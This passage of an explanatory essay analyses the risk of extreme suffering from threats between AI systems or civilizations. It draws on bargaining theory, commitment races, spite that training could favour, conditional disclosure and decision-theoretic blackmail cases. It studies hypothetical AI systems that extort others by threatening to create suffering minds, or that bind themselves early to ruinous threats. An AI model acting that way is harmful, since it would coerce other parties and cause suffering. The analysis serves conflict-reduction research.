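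The formula may be too optimistic in assuming that everyone else uses their resources as well as possible. A threatener would try to make its minds suffer as much as possible, while few others would try as hard to make minds happy. In a passage of the Forethought summary that sets s-risks aside, MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is only about 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. Suppose ordinary uses of resources produce 0.05 per unit where the best would produce 1. The total is then zero when *f* = 0.05/(0.05 + *k*). With *k* = 1, the share that cancels all the good drops from 50 percent to under 5 percent.

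The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it treats *f* and *k* as independent. The worse B finds each unit of suffering, the less of it A has to threaten. Suppose B values each of its galaxies at 1 and thinks A would do nothing of value with them. To get three galaxies, A has to threaten something B considers at least as bad as a loss of 3. If *k* is 99, three hundredths of a galaxy of suffering is enough. If B refuses, it loses about as much as it would have by handing over the galaxies, whatever the value of *k*. So a very high *k* doesn't necessarily mean a catastrophe by B's own standards.

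This reassurance has limits. Three hundredths of a galaxy is still about 3 billion stars. A doesn't know exactly how much B cares, so it might threaten far more than the minimum to be safe. In the payoff table from Clifton's agenda, B loses 10 if A carries out the threat, twice the 5 it loses by giving in. Several civilizations could also make separate threats over the same three galaxies. Someone who minds suffering more than B does would count the damage as larger.

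### The case for doubting all this

In considering whether it would be good for humanity to survive and settle space, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect few future agents to want suffering. Of all the goals an agent could have, hardly any are the exact opposite of ours, and a great many are unrelated to ours. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, for example, is not opposed to flourishing life. Most people would rather see others happy than miserable, and societies make rules against hurting people.

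They also put numbers to this, which they call wild guesses. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on aims we would endorse after reflection as on the opposite aims. They give a 20 percent chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about, and assume that if it does, a quarter of the well-meant spending would go to relieving their suffering. On these assumptions, 2.5 percent of all spending on both kinds of aims would create suffering and about 5 percent would relieve it. The result depends heavily on the ratio. At 10 to 1, 10 percent would create suffering and 4.5 percent would relieve it.

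None of this applies directly to A, which, like the paperclip-making AI, doesn't want suffering for its own sake. Sadists are rare, which is a good reason to expect little suffering of that kind, but the 40-to-1 ratio leaves out agents like A that would use suffering only as a means to something else.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept in a footnote that blackmail could lead someone to create minds designed to suffer, especially where altruistic and indifferent agents share the universe. They expect this to use few resources, because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. Elsewhere they argue that agents who care nothing for each other can still lose less by compromising than by fighting, and that a civilization able to avoid extinction and settle space is probably good at coordinating.

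Executed threats are bad for both sides, as Clifton's payoffs show, but A gains 5 if B gives in. If B accepts an offer, A has to deliver what it promised, whereas if B gives in to a threat, A only has to stay ready to act. An indifferent A that expects B to give in may therefore prefer a threat to an offer.

Trade has advantages for A. A may be running billions of digital workers anyway, and treating them better might take few resources. B would offer a lot in return, and would have no reason to arm itself or retaliate afterwards. According to the Forethought essay, this kind of bargain should be possible even if only a minority cares about digital minds. Most dealings between civilizations could therefore plausibly be trades. But A could sell B better conditions for its workers and still threaten to create new minds that suffer. And if *k* is large, even a small share of resources spent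 on suffering could do great harm. When *k* is 99, 1 percent is enough to cancel out the value of everything else.

The remaining objection is the lack of direct empirical evidence, which DiGiovanni, citing Brauner and Grosse-Holz, gives as a general reason to think s-risks very improbable. For threats between space-faring civilizations, this absence is weak evidence, because nobody has observed any such civilization. But without direct evidence, the premises about digital minds, suffering that takes few resources to create, and targets that care about that suffering rest on argument alone, and a long argument deserves less confidence than any one of its uncertain steps.

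### Has anyone estimated the probability?

No one seems to have published a figure for the chance that executed threats, or conflict between AI systems more generally, will cause an s-risk. Researchers have instead published rankings and verbal guesses. The Center on Long-Term Risk, introducing its work on systems with several AI agents, said that several agential s-risks are among the largest s-risks in expectation. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours guesses in its problem profile *‘S-risks’* that the likelihood is "very low", and much lower than that of human extinction. DiGiovanni also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. None of them gives a number or a calculation. Tomasik's 70 percent figure is a personal judgment about space colonization as a whole, not an estimate of the risk from threats or conflict.

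These statements can all be true. The Center on Long-Term Risk is comparing s-risks with one another, and "in expectation" means probability multiplied by size, so an unlikely catastrophe can rank high if it is large enough. 80,000 Hours also uses a narrower definition. Its guess concerns outcomes worse than human extinction, which it thinks are much less likely than suffering on a very large scale. In the formula above, a future is worse than an empty one only if threats take more than 1/(1 + *k*) of all resources, whereas the suffering that one star could power would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

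Nobody has published a careful estimate, unsurprisingly given that fewer than 50 people work on s-risks worldwide, by 80,000 Hours' count. An estimate would have to combine the chances that two such civilizations meet, that one cares about suffering and the other doesn't, and that a threat follows and the target refuses. The models of expanding civilizations offer some basis for estimating the chance of a meeting. We have only theory for estimating the chance that A would then carry out its threat, when building the minds can no longer gain it anything from B.

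## Why would a threat be carried out if it hurts both sides?

In Clifton's payoff table, carrying out the threat leaves A at −2 and B at −10. If B had paid A 1 instead, A would have been better off by 3 and B by 9. Two rational civilizations should be able to reach such a deal, so it is not obvious why either would let the threat go ahead.

Political scientists have the same puzzle about war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates it with two parties dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, suppose A would win with probability *w*, and fighting costs A a fraction *a* of the prize and B a fraction *b*. Both then prefer any division that gives A a share between *w − a* and *w + b*. This range exists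 as long as fighting costs something and neither side enjoys gambling.

An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from settling within the range. It is not enough to show that each side expected to gain from the war, or that no world government existed to stop it. Fearon considers three possible obstacles: private information that one side has reason to misrepresent, an inability to commit to keeping a deal, and a prize that nobody can divide. All three could also affect threats.

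### When A doesn't know how much B cares

Suppose B would give up at most *v* to keep the minds from suffering. B knows *v*, but as far as A can tell, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A has bound itself to carry out the threat if B refuses, which would cost A *c*. A then demands a payment *p*.

B pays if *v* is greater than *p*, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Otherwise B refuses, and A carries out the threat. A's expected gain is

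*p*(1 − *p*) − *cp*.

The first term is the payment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, and the second is what A loses by carrying out the threat multiplied by the chance of having to. A gains more from a larger demand if B pays, but B is more likely to refuse it. A's expected gain is greatest when *p* = (1 − *c*)/2.

| Cost to A of carrying out the threat (*c*) | Best demand (*p*) | A's expected gain | Chance that A carries out the threat |
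|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |

With *c* = 0.2, A demands 0.4 and carries out the threat 40 percent of the time. A could lower the risk to 10 percent by demanding only 0.1, but its expected gain would fall from 0.16 to 0.07. Neither side makes a mistake. A accepts a known risk, and B refuses only when giving in would be worse for B. If A knew *v*, it would demand slightly less than *v*, B would always give in, and A would never have to carry out the threat.

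This model is a special case of one in Fearon's appendix, in which only B knows how much it would lose by fighting. Fearon proves, for a broad class of probability distributions, that some risk of war remains whenever A's own losses from fighting would be small enough. The 40 percent figure depends on every value of *v* being equally likely. If A were nearly certain that *v* was close to 0.8, it could demand a little less than that and would almost always get it. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The less A would lose by carrying out the threat, the more often it does so, which is worrying if suffering takes few resources to produce.

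In the model, A carries out the threat only when B's *v* is below 0.4, and B then loses 0.2 on average. Because *v* measures how much B cares, a small loss to B does not mean that the minds suffer any less.

### Why B can't just tell A

B can't prevent the executed threat just by announcing how much it cares. Whatever its true *v*, B wants a smaller demand, so it has reason to say that *v* is low, and A learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves a version of this for war. If messages don't themselves change either side's payoff and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B says, and talking doesn't change the risk of war.

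The crisis before the First World War shows how this can happen. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to sound tough whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany was also hiding how strongly it supported Austria because it did not want to look like the aggressor, so its chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain's foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, and by then Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

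Actions can be more convincing than words if they require sacrifices that a less determined party wouldn't make. States mobilize troops to show resolve, for example, but mobilizing can itself make war more likely. Similarly, if B suspected A of bluffing, A could start building the machines, or it could make a small number of minds suffer and threaten to do the same to many more. The second option would cause some suffering even if B then gave in.

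### Deals that nobody can guarantee

Even if A and B know everything about each other, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of Finland's main reasons for refusing was that it couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had clearly wished to avoid.

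B has the same reason to refuse A. In Clifton's table, B loses 5 by giving in once and 10 if A carries out the threat. But if A would use the new galaxies to make two more demands of the same size, B would lose 15 in total by giving in. Both sides would prefer a single concession followed by peace, but A can't credibly promise that. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that for any coercion to succeed, the target must believe that the threatener will act if the target refuses and hold back if it complies.

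An AI system that can bind itself to carry out a threat might also be able to bind itself never to make another. This would remove much of the problem between A and B, but a third civilization might still see B give in and make its own demand. Fearon notes that small states sometimes fight losing wars to show others that they are hard to subjugate, and B might let A carry out its threat for a similar reason.

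Fearon finds indivisible prizes a less convincing explanation. Two princes can't both sit on the Spanish throne, but their backers could in principle take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser. Sicilian mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. This makes sense, because a lottery would settle the dispute if the loser could be relied on to accept the result. A and B can also divide resources very finely. If three galaxies are too many, A can ask for one, or for a few million stars.

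### Commitment races

In the model above, A binds itself while B remains free to respond. If B could bind itself too, each side would want to do so first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains the danger of this race using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. These payoffs are illustrative, with driver 1's listed first.

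| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If driver 1 visibly throws out the steering wheel, driver 2 can only choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10), and so swerves. Each driver therefore wants to throw out the wheel first.

Now suppose each driver has to decide without knowing what the other has done. If *q* is the chance that the other driver has already thrown out their wheel, and anyone who still has a wheel will swerve, then throwing yours out gives an expected payoff of (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, and keeping it gives −*q*. Throwing it out is better whenever *q* is below 10 percent. If both drivers think the chance is lower than that, both throw out their wheels, and they crash.

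Kokotajlo argues that AI systems that choose only by expected consequences are prone to races to commit first. They would threaten anyone likely to give in, and would give in to any credible threat themselves unless they were worried enough about their reputation. Such a system would therefore gain a great deal by committing before the others.

An agent gains an advantage from a commitment if the other side learns about it while still free to adapt. This is what Kokotajlo means by being first, and it has little to do with which side committed earlier. Two civilizations 500 million light years apart could each make a commitment millions of years before learning about the other's, so neither would gain an advantage by committing earlier. Suppose A has bound itself to carry out its threats and B has bound itself never to give in. Each policy could have worked well against an uncommitted opponent,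 but together they guarantee that if A threatens B, the threat will be carried out.

A threat that hurts both sides can be carried out even if neither side wants to extort anything. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to severely punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are two mathematical rules for dividing gains fairly, and they sometimes give different results. When the systems meet many years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they end up in all-out war.

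Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit first discourages careful thought, even in an advanced AI that could see this coming. An AI that spends longer thinking may learn about another's commitment first, and then it has to adapt. AI systems might therefore bind themselves early, when they know much less than they will later. People rarely carry out devastating threats today, but AI systems might do so more often. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do it by changing its own code.

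It is unclear how serious the problem is. Kokotajlo describes these as strong claims "weakly held" and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the race by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster. That would be useful, but A's commitment to punish refusal and B's commitment never to pay are more than slightly incompatible.

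### How selection or training could favor spite

So far, we have assumed that A sees harming B only as a loss to itself. A spiteful A would value harming B in itself and would give up something to do so. DiGiovanni suggests that selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful could also make AI systems vengeful.

Competition for relative standing can favor carrying out a threat that hurts both sides. Suppose an AI in training can give up 2 points to make its opponent lose 10. This is a bad move if training rewards a high score, but a good one if training rewards beating the opponent, because the AI gains 8 points relative to its rival. With ten opponents, making one of them lose 10 points would lower their average score by only 1, so the AI would lose 1 point relative to that average. Spite is therefore most useful in contests between very few parties, such as training against a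 single opponent and perhaps rivalry between two neighboring civilizations.

A reputation for vengeance can also help in bargaining. An agent that wants to punish those who refuse doesn't need a timer or a penalty clause to make its threats believable. If its targets can see that it wants this, they will give in more often. A training process that rewards winning concessions could therefore strengthen the desire to punish.

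If A values each unit of B's loss at *s* units of its own gain, its best demand in the model of demands becomes (1 + *s* − *c*)/(2 + *s*). With *c* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.25, that is about 0.47, so A carries out the threat 47 percent of the time instead of 40. A is still making a threat, because it wouldn't harm B unprovoked. It would lose 0.2 by doing so and expect satisfaction worth only 0.125 on average. With much stronger spite, A might prefer harming B to any payment B was willing to make, and no deal would be possible.

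This argument is about what training could reward, and it doesn't establish how often training would produce spite. Developers can also choose what to reward, and an AI that learns only from its own score has no direct incentive to lower anyone else's.

### Couldn't AI systems inspect each other?

If advanced AI systems could open their code and records to each other, A could read *v* directly and would never have to carry out a threat.

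B might not agree to inspection. In the model with *c* = 0.2, B pays 0.4 in 60 percent of cases and loses an average of 0.2 in the rest, for an expected loss of 0.32. If A could see *v* and demand nearly all of it, B's expected loss would rise to 0.5, and A's expected gain would rise from 0.16 to 0.5. Inspection would prevent the suffering but make extortion about three times as profitable.

When parties can prove what they say, they sometimes reveal the truth because silence would look suspicious. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example where this fails. One country offers another a split of some territory, without knowing whether the other's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war. The strong country could prove its strength and avoid war by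 letting in inspectors. But it also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would find out which. The first country wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, but would attack if it knew where to strike. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each party hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other party's device before revealing anything. The strong country's device could reveal everything if the other device was bound to accept an agreed split and not to attack. Otherwise it would reveal nothing and punish the other country.

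They prove that such devices can support, in equilibrium, any outcome that the parties can bring about and that gives each party at least as much as it could expect to get while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include peaceful settlements that waste nothing, even where no party would have disclosed its secrets unconditionally.

The proof assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure, that the devices can identify each other exactly, and that all parties start from the same probabilities. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve. The theorem shows that A and B can avoid the waste of an executed threat, but it doesn't protect B from extortion. If A can punish B by making minds suffer, a deal in which B hands over three galaxies to avoid this can also be an equilibrium.

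Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, look at when disclosure and commitment would fail to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems. Clifton and colleagues list two barriers to using these tools at all:

- **Early pressure.** If several AI systems are gaining power at about the same time, adopting technology that makes cooperation easier may be strategically risky for each of them.
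- **Computational limits.** There may be fundamental obstacles to making a commitment or a disclosure credible. Checking which program really controls A could be one of them.

They also list two causes of conflict that would remain even if the tools worked. One is preferences that favor conflict, such as spite. If A would rather harm B than accept any deal, learning this about A doesn't prevent the conflict. The other is miscoordination, in which each side insists on a different acceptable deal, as in the game of Chicken.

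*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how coordination can fail even when programs read each other's code. Two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time for their owners. One owner prefers slot 1 and the other prefers slot 2, but both would rather have either slot than no meeting. Each owner expects the other's assistant to push for its own favorite slot but to yield to a program that never yields. So each submits a program that never yields, and there is no meeting. Both owners made the best choice given what they expected, but their expectations were wrong, and they could not choose again once the programs could read each other's code.

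### How often do threats between states work?

The best available evidence on real threats comes from states. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state threatened military force unless another made some change, such as giving up territory. The targets complied fully in 87 cases, or 41 percent.

| Threats between states | Full compliance |
|---|---|
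| All | 41% |
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target | 36% |
| Threatener spent less | 60% |
| Threatener had nuclear weapons and the target didn't | 18% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 46% |
| Threatener made a show of force | 50% |
| No show of force | 13% |

The difference that a show of force makes fits the idea that costly signals are more convincing than words. The lower success rate of stronger states is more surprising. One explanation, from the model of demands, is that a threatener that would lose little by using force asks for more and is refused more often. Sechser has suggested another, that a target has more reason to protect its reputation by standing firm when the challenger is powerful. Both could be true, and these simple comparisons can't distinguish between them.

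The evidence on nuclear threats is less clear than the table suggests. The chapter *Standoffs*, which examines more than 200 threats, also finds that nuclear states do no better than others. It argues that using nuclear weapons would harm the threatener too much for the threat to be believable. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) finds that nuclear threats succeed 30 percent of the time. If A could create suffering minds with little harm to itself, B would have less reason to doubt the threat on those grounds.

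These figures are weak evidence of how often A would succeed, and even weaker evidence of how often it would carry out a threat. The threats Sechser counts as failures include some where the target gave up part of what the threatener wanted, and some where the threatener was bluffing, so the 59 percent of threats that failed can't be compared with the 40 percent that A carries out in the model. States also choose when to make threats, so the recorded cases aren't a random sample of disputes. Sechser also left out unspoken threats and those made during a war.

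Many of the states in the data could also take what they wanted by force. When Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies drove its army out. Building suffering minds would not enable A to take what it wants by force.

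## Would refusing to give in stop threats?

A civilization gains from a threat only if its target gives in, so if it foresees a refusal, it does better not to make the threat. If everyone knows that a civilization will never give in, it should therefore receive no threats, and no one would create suffering minds to carry one out.

But refusing looks like a mistake once A has made the threat. If A's machines are already running on a timer, B loses 5 by paying and 10 by refusing in Clifton's payoff table, even if it swore never to pay. Whether B will refuse depends partly on how it makes decisions.

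### A blackmailer who predicts her victim

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that will have the best effects from now on. *Functional Decision Theory*, a 2017 paper by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that this makes an agent easy to exploit. One of its cases is Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that, if published, would do $1,000,000 of damage each to her victim and herself. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She can predict perfectly whether the victim will pay, and she starts the program only if he will, because she doesn't want to ruin herself.

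Suppose the blackmail letter arrives. A victim who follows causal decision theory reasons that the program is already running and that losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, so the victim pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw that the victim would pay.

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure, and asks what else would be different if that output were different. The blackmailer's prediction would be, because she worked out the output in advance. If the procedure leads to paying, the agent receives the letter and loses $1,000. If it leads to refusing, the blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program. The agent therefore refuses, and would refuse even after receiving the letter. Its choice doesn't have to influence the past for this to work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and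 the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which get the same answer to a sum without affecting each other.

Updateless decision theory also recommends refusal. An updateless agent chooses the policy that would have been best before it knew whether anyone would threaten it, and follows it whatever happens.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time, refusing loses $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. At 0.11 percent it loses $1,100, and an FDT agent would pay. (The paper prints 0.011 percent, apparently by mistake, since refusing would then lose only $110.) In general, refusing is the better policy if

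chance of a mistaken threat × harm if the threat is carried out < loss from paying.

With Clifton's payoffs, B should refuse if A mistakes refusers for civilizations that would give in less than half the time. But A can lower this threshold by threatening greater harm. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad for B as losing the galaxies, refusing is better only if A makes this mistake less than once in 1,000 cases. Mistakes also hurt A, so it has a reason to predict carefully, but the reason is weak if creating suffering takes few resources.

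A second case, XOR Blackmail, targets evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. A homeowner hears a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in just two situations: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would mean she has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays.

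Paying does nothing about termites, though. If one house in a hundred has them, owners who would pay get the letter 99 percent of the time and lose $1,000 each time, while owners who would refuse get it 1 percent of the time and pay nothing. Both groups have termites equally often. Causal decision theory and FDT both recommend refusing. The letter isn't strictly a threat, because the sender does nothing to the house, but the sender can still use it to extract money from someone who pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites.

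A defender of causal decision theory can accept much of this, because an agent that follows the theory would also want to bind itself to refuse if it could do so before the blackmailer made her prediction. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that FDT is a theory of commitment and not a rival to the older theories. This dispute may matter little to B, which could have millions of years to bind itself before it meets A. A more practical problem is that nobody has a general method for working out which things in the world depend on an agent's decision procedure, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. B would have to judge whether A had predicted B's response or simply threatened everyone it met.

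### What if A ignores the refusal?

The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail adapts to her victim by threatening only people she doesn't expect to refuse. A could instead commit to making its threat even if it foresees that B will refuse, and leave B to adapt. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse and the threatener might hold back, but it seems just as plausible that the threatener would commit to its threat and the target would give in.

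The table below applies Clifton's payoffs to two policies for each side.

| | A threatens regardless | A threatens only if it foresees payment |
|---|---|---|
| **B refuses regardless** | B: −10, A: −2 | B: 0, A: 0 |
| **B pays only if it foresees that A would threaten regardless** | B: −5, A: 5 | B: 0, A: 0 |

Each commitment succeeds only if the other side adapts. In this table, B never does worse by adapting than by refusing no matter what. A firm refusal helps B only if A takes it into account when choosing its own policy, and A can likewise hope that B will take A's commitment into account.

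DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that updateless reasoning doesn't solve this problem. It can prevent commitments that overlook basic contingencies, but each side still has an incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other's, as in a commitment race. Soto suggests in a 2024 post, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, that updateless agents may coordinate worse because they can get stuck with their initial beliefs. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

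The prospect of retaliation could also make refusal the better choice. In Baumann's example, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and demands $1,000 not to. The threat is worthwhile for her if Bob's chance of paying is above one in three. Now suppose Bob is certain to respond to an attack by destroying $2,000 of Alice's money, at a cost of $1,000 to himself. Alice would then lose $2,500 by carrying out the threat, so she needs a 71 percent chance of payment. Several potential targets could also agree to punish anyone who threatens one of them. But retaliation has to be believable too, and it makes the outcome worse for both sides if the threat is carried out anyway.

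Baumann also suggests that an updateless threatener might decide never to extort anyone, because before it knew its position it was as likely to be a target as a threatener. If the two sides' payoffs in Clifton's table are comparable, a successful threat gives them an average of 0, the same as no threat, and an executed threat gives them −6. Any risk of execution therefore makes extortion a bad policy from that starting point. The argument works only if A thinks its decision is strongly linked to those of other civilizations and sets aside what it now knows, including that nobody can use suffering to threaten it.

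Baumann's *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* argues that changing how threateners behave may be just as important as changing how targets respond. Every executed threat has both a threatener and a target, so a civilization we know nothing about is as likely to be one as the other. Baumann adds the caveat that we may have much more influence over some civilizations than others.

### When A doesn't believe the refusal

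B's announcement that it never gives in is no more convincing than its claims about how much it cares. Suppose every civilization announces a policy of refusal and A can't tell which ones mean it. With Clifton's payoffs, threatening is worthwhile for A if more than two in seven (about 29 percent) are bluffing. If 70 percent mean it, A threatens them all and carries out 70 percent of its threats, but if 72 percent mean it, A threatens nobody.

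So refusal can do more harm than good when it is common, but not common enough to deter A. If every civilization gave in, A would never have to carry out a threat. As more of them sincerely refuse, A carries out more threats, until refusal is so common that A stops making them. B can avoid having a threat carried out against it if it can prove its policy to A, for example by opening its code to inspection, but it then faces the problems with disclosure described earlier.

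Threateners might also punish civilizations for refusing. A policy of never giving in makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to punish those who adopt it to discourage others. Baumann notes that they would direct the punishment at what the target really cares about, because nothing else would deter it from adopting the policy. Baumann doesn't consider this a decisive objection. A promise to punish refusers is itself a threat, and a civilization that ignores all threats would ignore this one too. But A might still punish B if it thought that less determined civilizations would take notice.

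### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky has also proposed a softer rule, under which B sometimes accepts unfair terms but never often enough for A to gain by proposing them. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a 2024 post by Mikhail Samin, explains the rule using the ultimatum game. A proposes how to divide 10 units. If B accepts, each gets its share, and if B refuses, both get nothing.

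Suppose A and B are dividing 10, B thinks 5 each is fair, and A offers it 4. A would keep 6, so B accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. If B accepts 80 percent of the time, A expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 a fair offer would have given it. B expects 3.2, but would get nothing if it always refused unfair offers. If A offers less, B must accept less often to keep A's expected share below 5.

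| A's offer to B | A keeps | B accepts with a probability just below | B expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 0.6 |

The rule works by sometimes leaving both sides with none of the 10 units. If A offers 4, this happens at least one time in six, even if A honestly misjudged what B would consider fair.

The same method helps much less against threats of suffering. With Clifton's payoffs, B can give in up to two times in seven before threats become worthwhile. But if A makes the threat anyway, it has to carry it out at least 71 percent of the time. If carrying it out loses A only 0.1 instead of 2, B can give in less than 2 percent of the time. The softer rule works best when the threatener has a lot to lose. For example, in a game of Chicken, winning might be worth 5, while swerving alone loses 1 and a crash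 loses each driver 100. A driver can then swerve 97 percent of the time against an opponent who never does, and the opponent will still do worse than if the two drivers had tossed a coin to decide who swerves.

The outcome also depends on how far apart the two sides' ideas of fairness are. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a 2013 post by Yudkowsky, presents an earlier, non-random version of the rule. In its example, two parties get 12 each with full cooperation and 8 each with none. The first thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. They might settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each then gets less than it would under either idea of fairness, so neither gains from having a self-serving one. Together they lose 3 of the 24 units available, but each still gets more than the 8 it would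 get without cooperation.

A reply to the post suggests wasting less by letting each party set the other's payoff. Each would then get what the other thinks it deserves, which is 11 for the first and 12 for the second. But each party could also reduce the other's payoff at no loss to itself, which would make threats easier. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because a party that insists on more ends up with less. Neither version includes a way to find the fair division, which is a subject of the next section.

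Larger disagreements about what is fair waste more. A commenter on Samin's post worries that in complicated real negotiations, the losses could be almost as bad as if nobody ever gave in, unless the parties revise their ideas of fairness. But a party that revises its idea of fairness whenever others reject it may become exploitable again.

Other commenters found further ways to exploit the rule:

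- **Repeated offers.** Suppose A first demands a 9–1 split, which B accepts half the time, and offers 5–5 whenever B refuses. A then expects 7 and B expects 3. B can prevent this by refusing to negotiate after rejecting an offer, but it would then miss better offers that A had honest reasons to make.
- **Threats disguised as nature.** B should get out of the way of a falling boulder, since refusing to move won't deter boulders. A therefore has a reason to make its threat look like a natural hazard, or to send a machine with no authority to negotiate. Samin replies that B should still refuse if someone created the hazard to influence it, but B has to be able to tell.

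B also needs to know A's payoffs to work out how often it can give in. If B knows nothing about them, Samin advises refusing outright, which brings back the risk that A will carry out the threat.

### Threats without contact

Two civilizations too far apart to ever exchange a signal might still reason about what the other would do. Some researchers think they could trade this way, which they call acausal trade. In *Acausal normalcy*, a 2023 post, Critch gives the example of a civilization that cares about animals and another that values paperclips. The first makes some paperclips because it expects the second, reasoning in the same way, to give some animals happy lives. A threat could in principle work similarly. One civilization would resolve to make minds suffer unless the other used some of its own galaxies to make things the first one values.

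This would be much harder than threatening a neighbor. A would never see whether B had complied, so it would have to predict B's choice from what it knows about civilizations like B. B would have to work out from reasoning alone that A exists, what it wants and whether it would follow through. B could also imagine countless other civilizations, some of which would punish it for doing what A wants.

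Refusal is also easier to maintain. B can't avoid receiving a neighbor's demand, but it learns of a demand from a civilization beyond its reach only if it reasons about what that civilization might want. If B has a policy of not acting on such reasoning, an A that predicts B well gains nothing by threatening it. A could still commit to punishing B regardless of its prediction, but it would be using resources on a threat that B might never think of.

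Critch doubts that individual bargains of this kind are the right focus. If A simulates B simulating A, and so on, the calculation never ends, so Critch expects civilizations to reason about each other in general terms instead. They might then arrive at norms that most civilizations could accept. Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, which means getting others' consent before entering their space or interfering with their affairs. For example, a distant civilization would need to get our consent in some way before filling our region with copies of itself.

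Critch doesn't discuss extortion directly, but a norm of consent seems to count against it. However, A could create the suffering minds within its own territory, without crossing any of B's boundaries. The norm would rule this out only if it protected the minds A creates or treated pressure on B as a violation in itself.

A review of Critch's post points out that the claim about boundaries has little mathematics behind it, and that the norms might depend on facts about the universe we don't know. Civilizations with less to fear from others would have less reason to be nice to them. It is also unclear whom the norms would protect, and our treatment of animals may already violate them. In another reply, a reader suggests that most of the civilizations involved might be AI systems that others created by accident, which would make their norms even harder to predict. Critch doesn't expect AI systems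 to discover and obey such norms automatically.

Civilizations that can meet have a more ordinary reason to adopt norms against extortion. Baumann argues that because extortion destroys value on average, civilizations have an interest in preventing it as long as they don't know whether they will be threateners or targets. Enforcement would still be difficult, because each would prefer to leave the work to others. A civilization that doesn't care about suffering might support a norm against extortion in general, which would also protect B, but it has little reason of its own to support one that covers only threats of suffering.

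### Refusing to pay ransom

Governments face a choice like B's when kidnappers demand a ransom. The United States has a public policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists. Baumann mentions this policy as a way to make refusal more believable, since a government that has announced it loses credibility if it pays.

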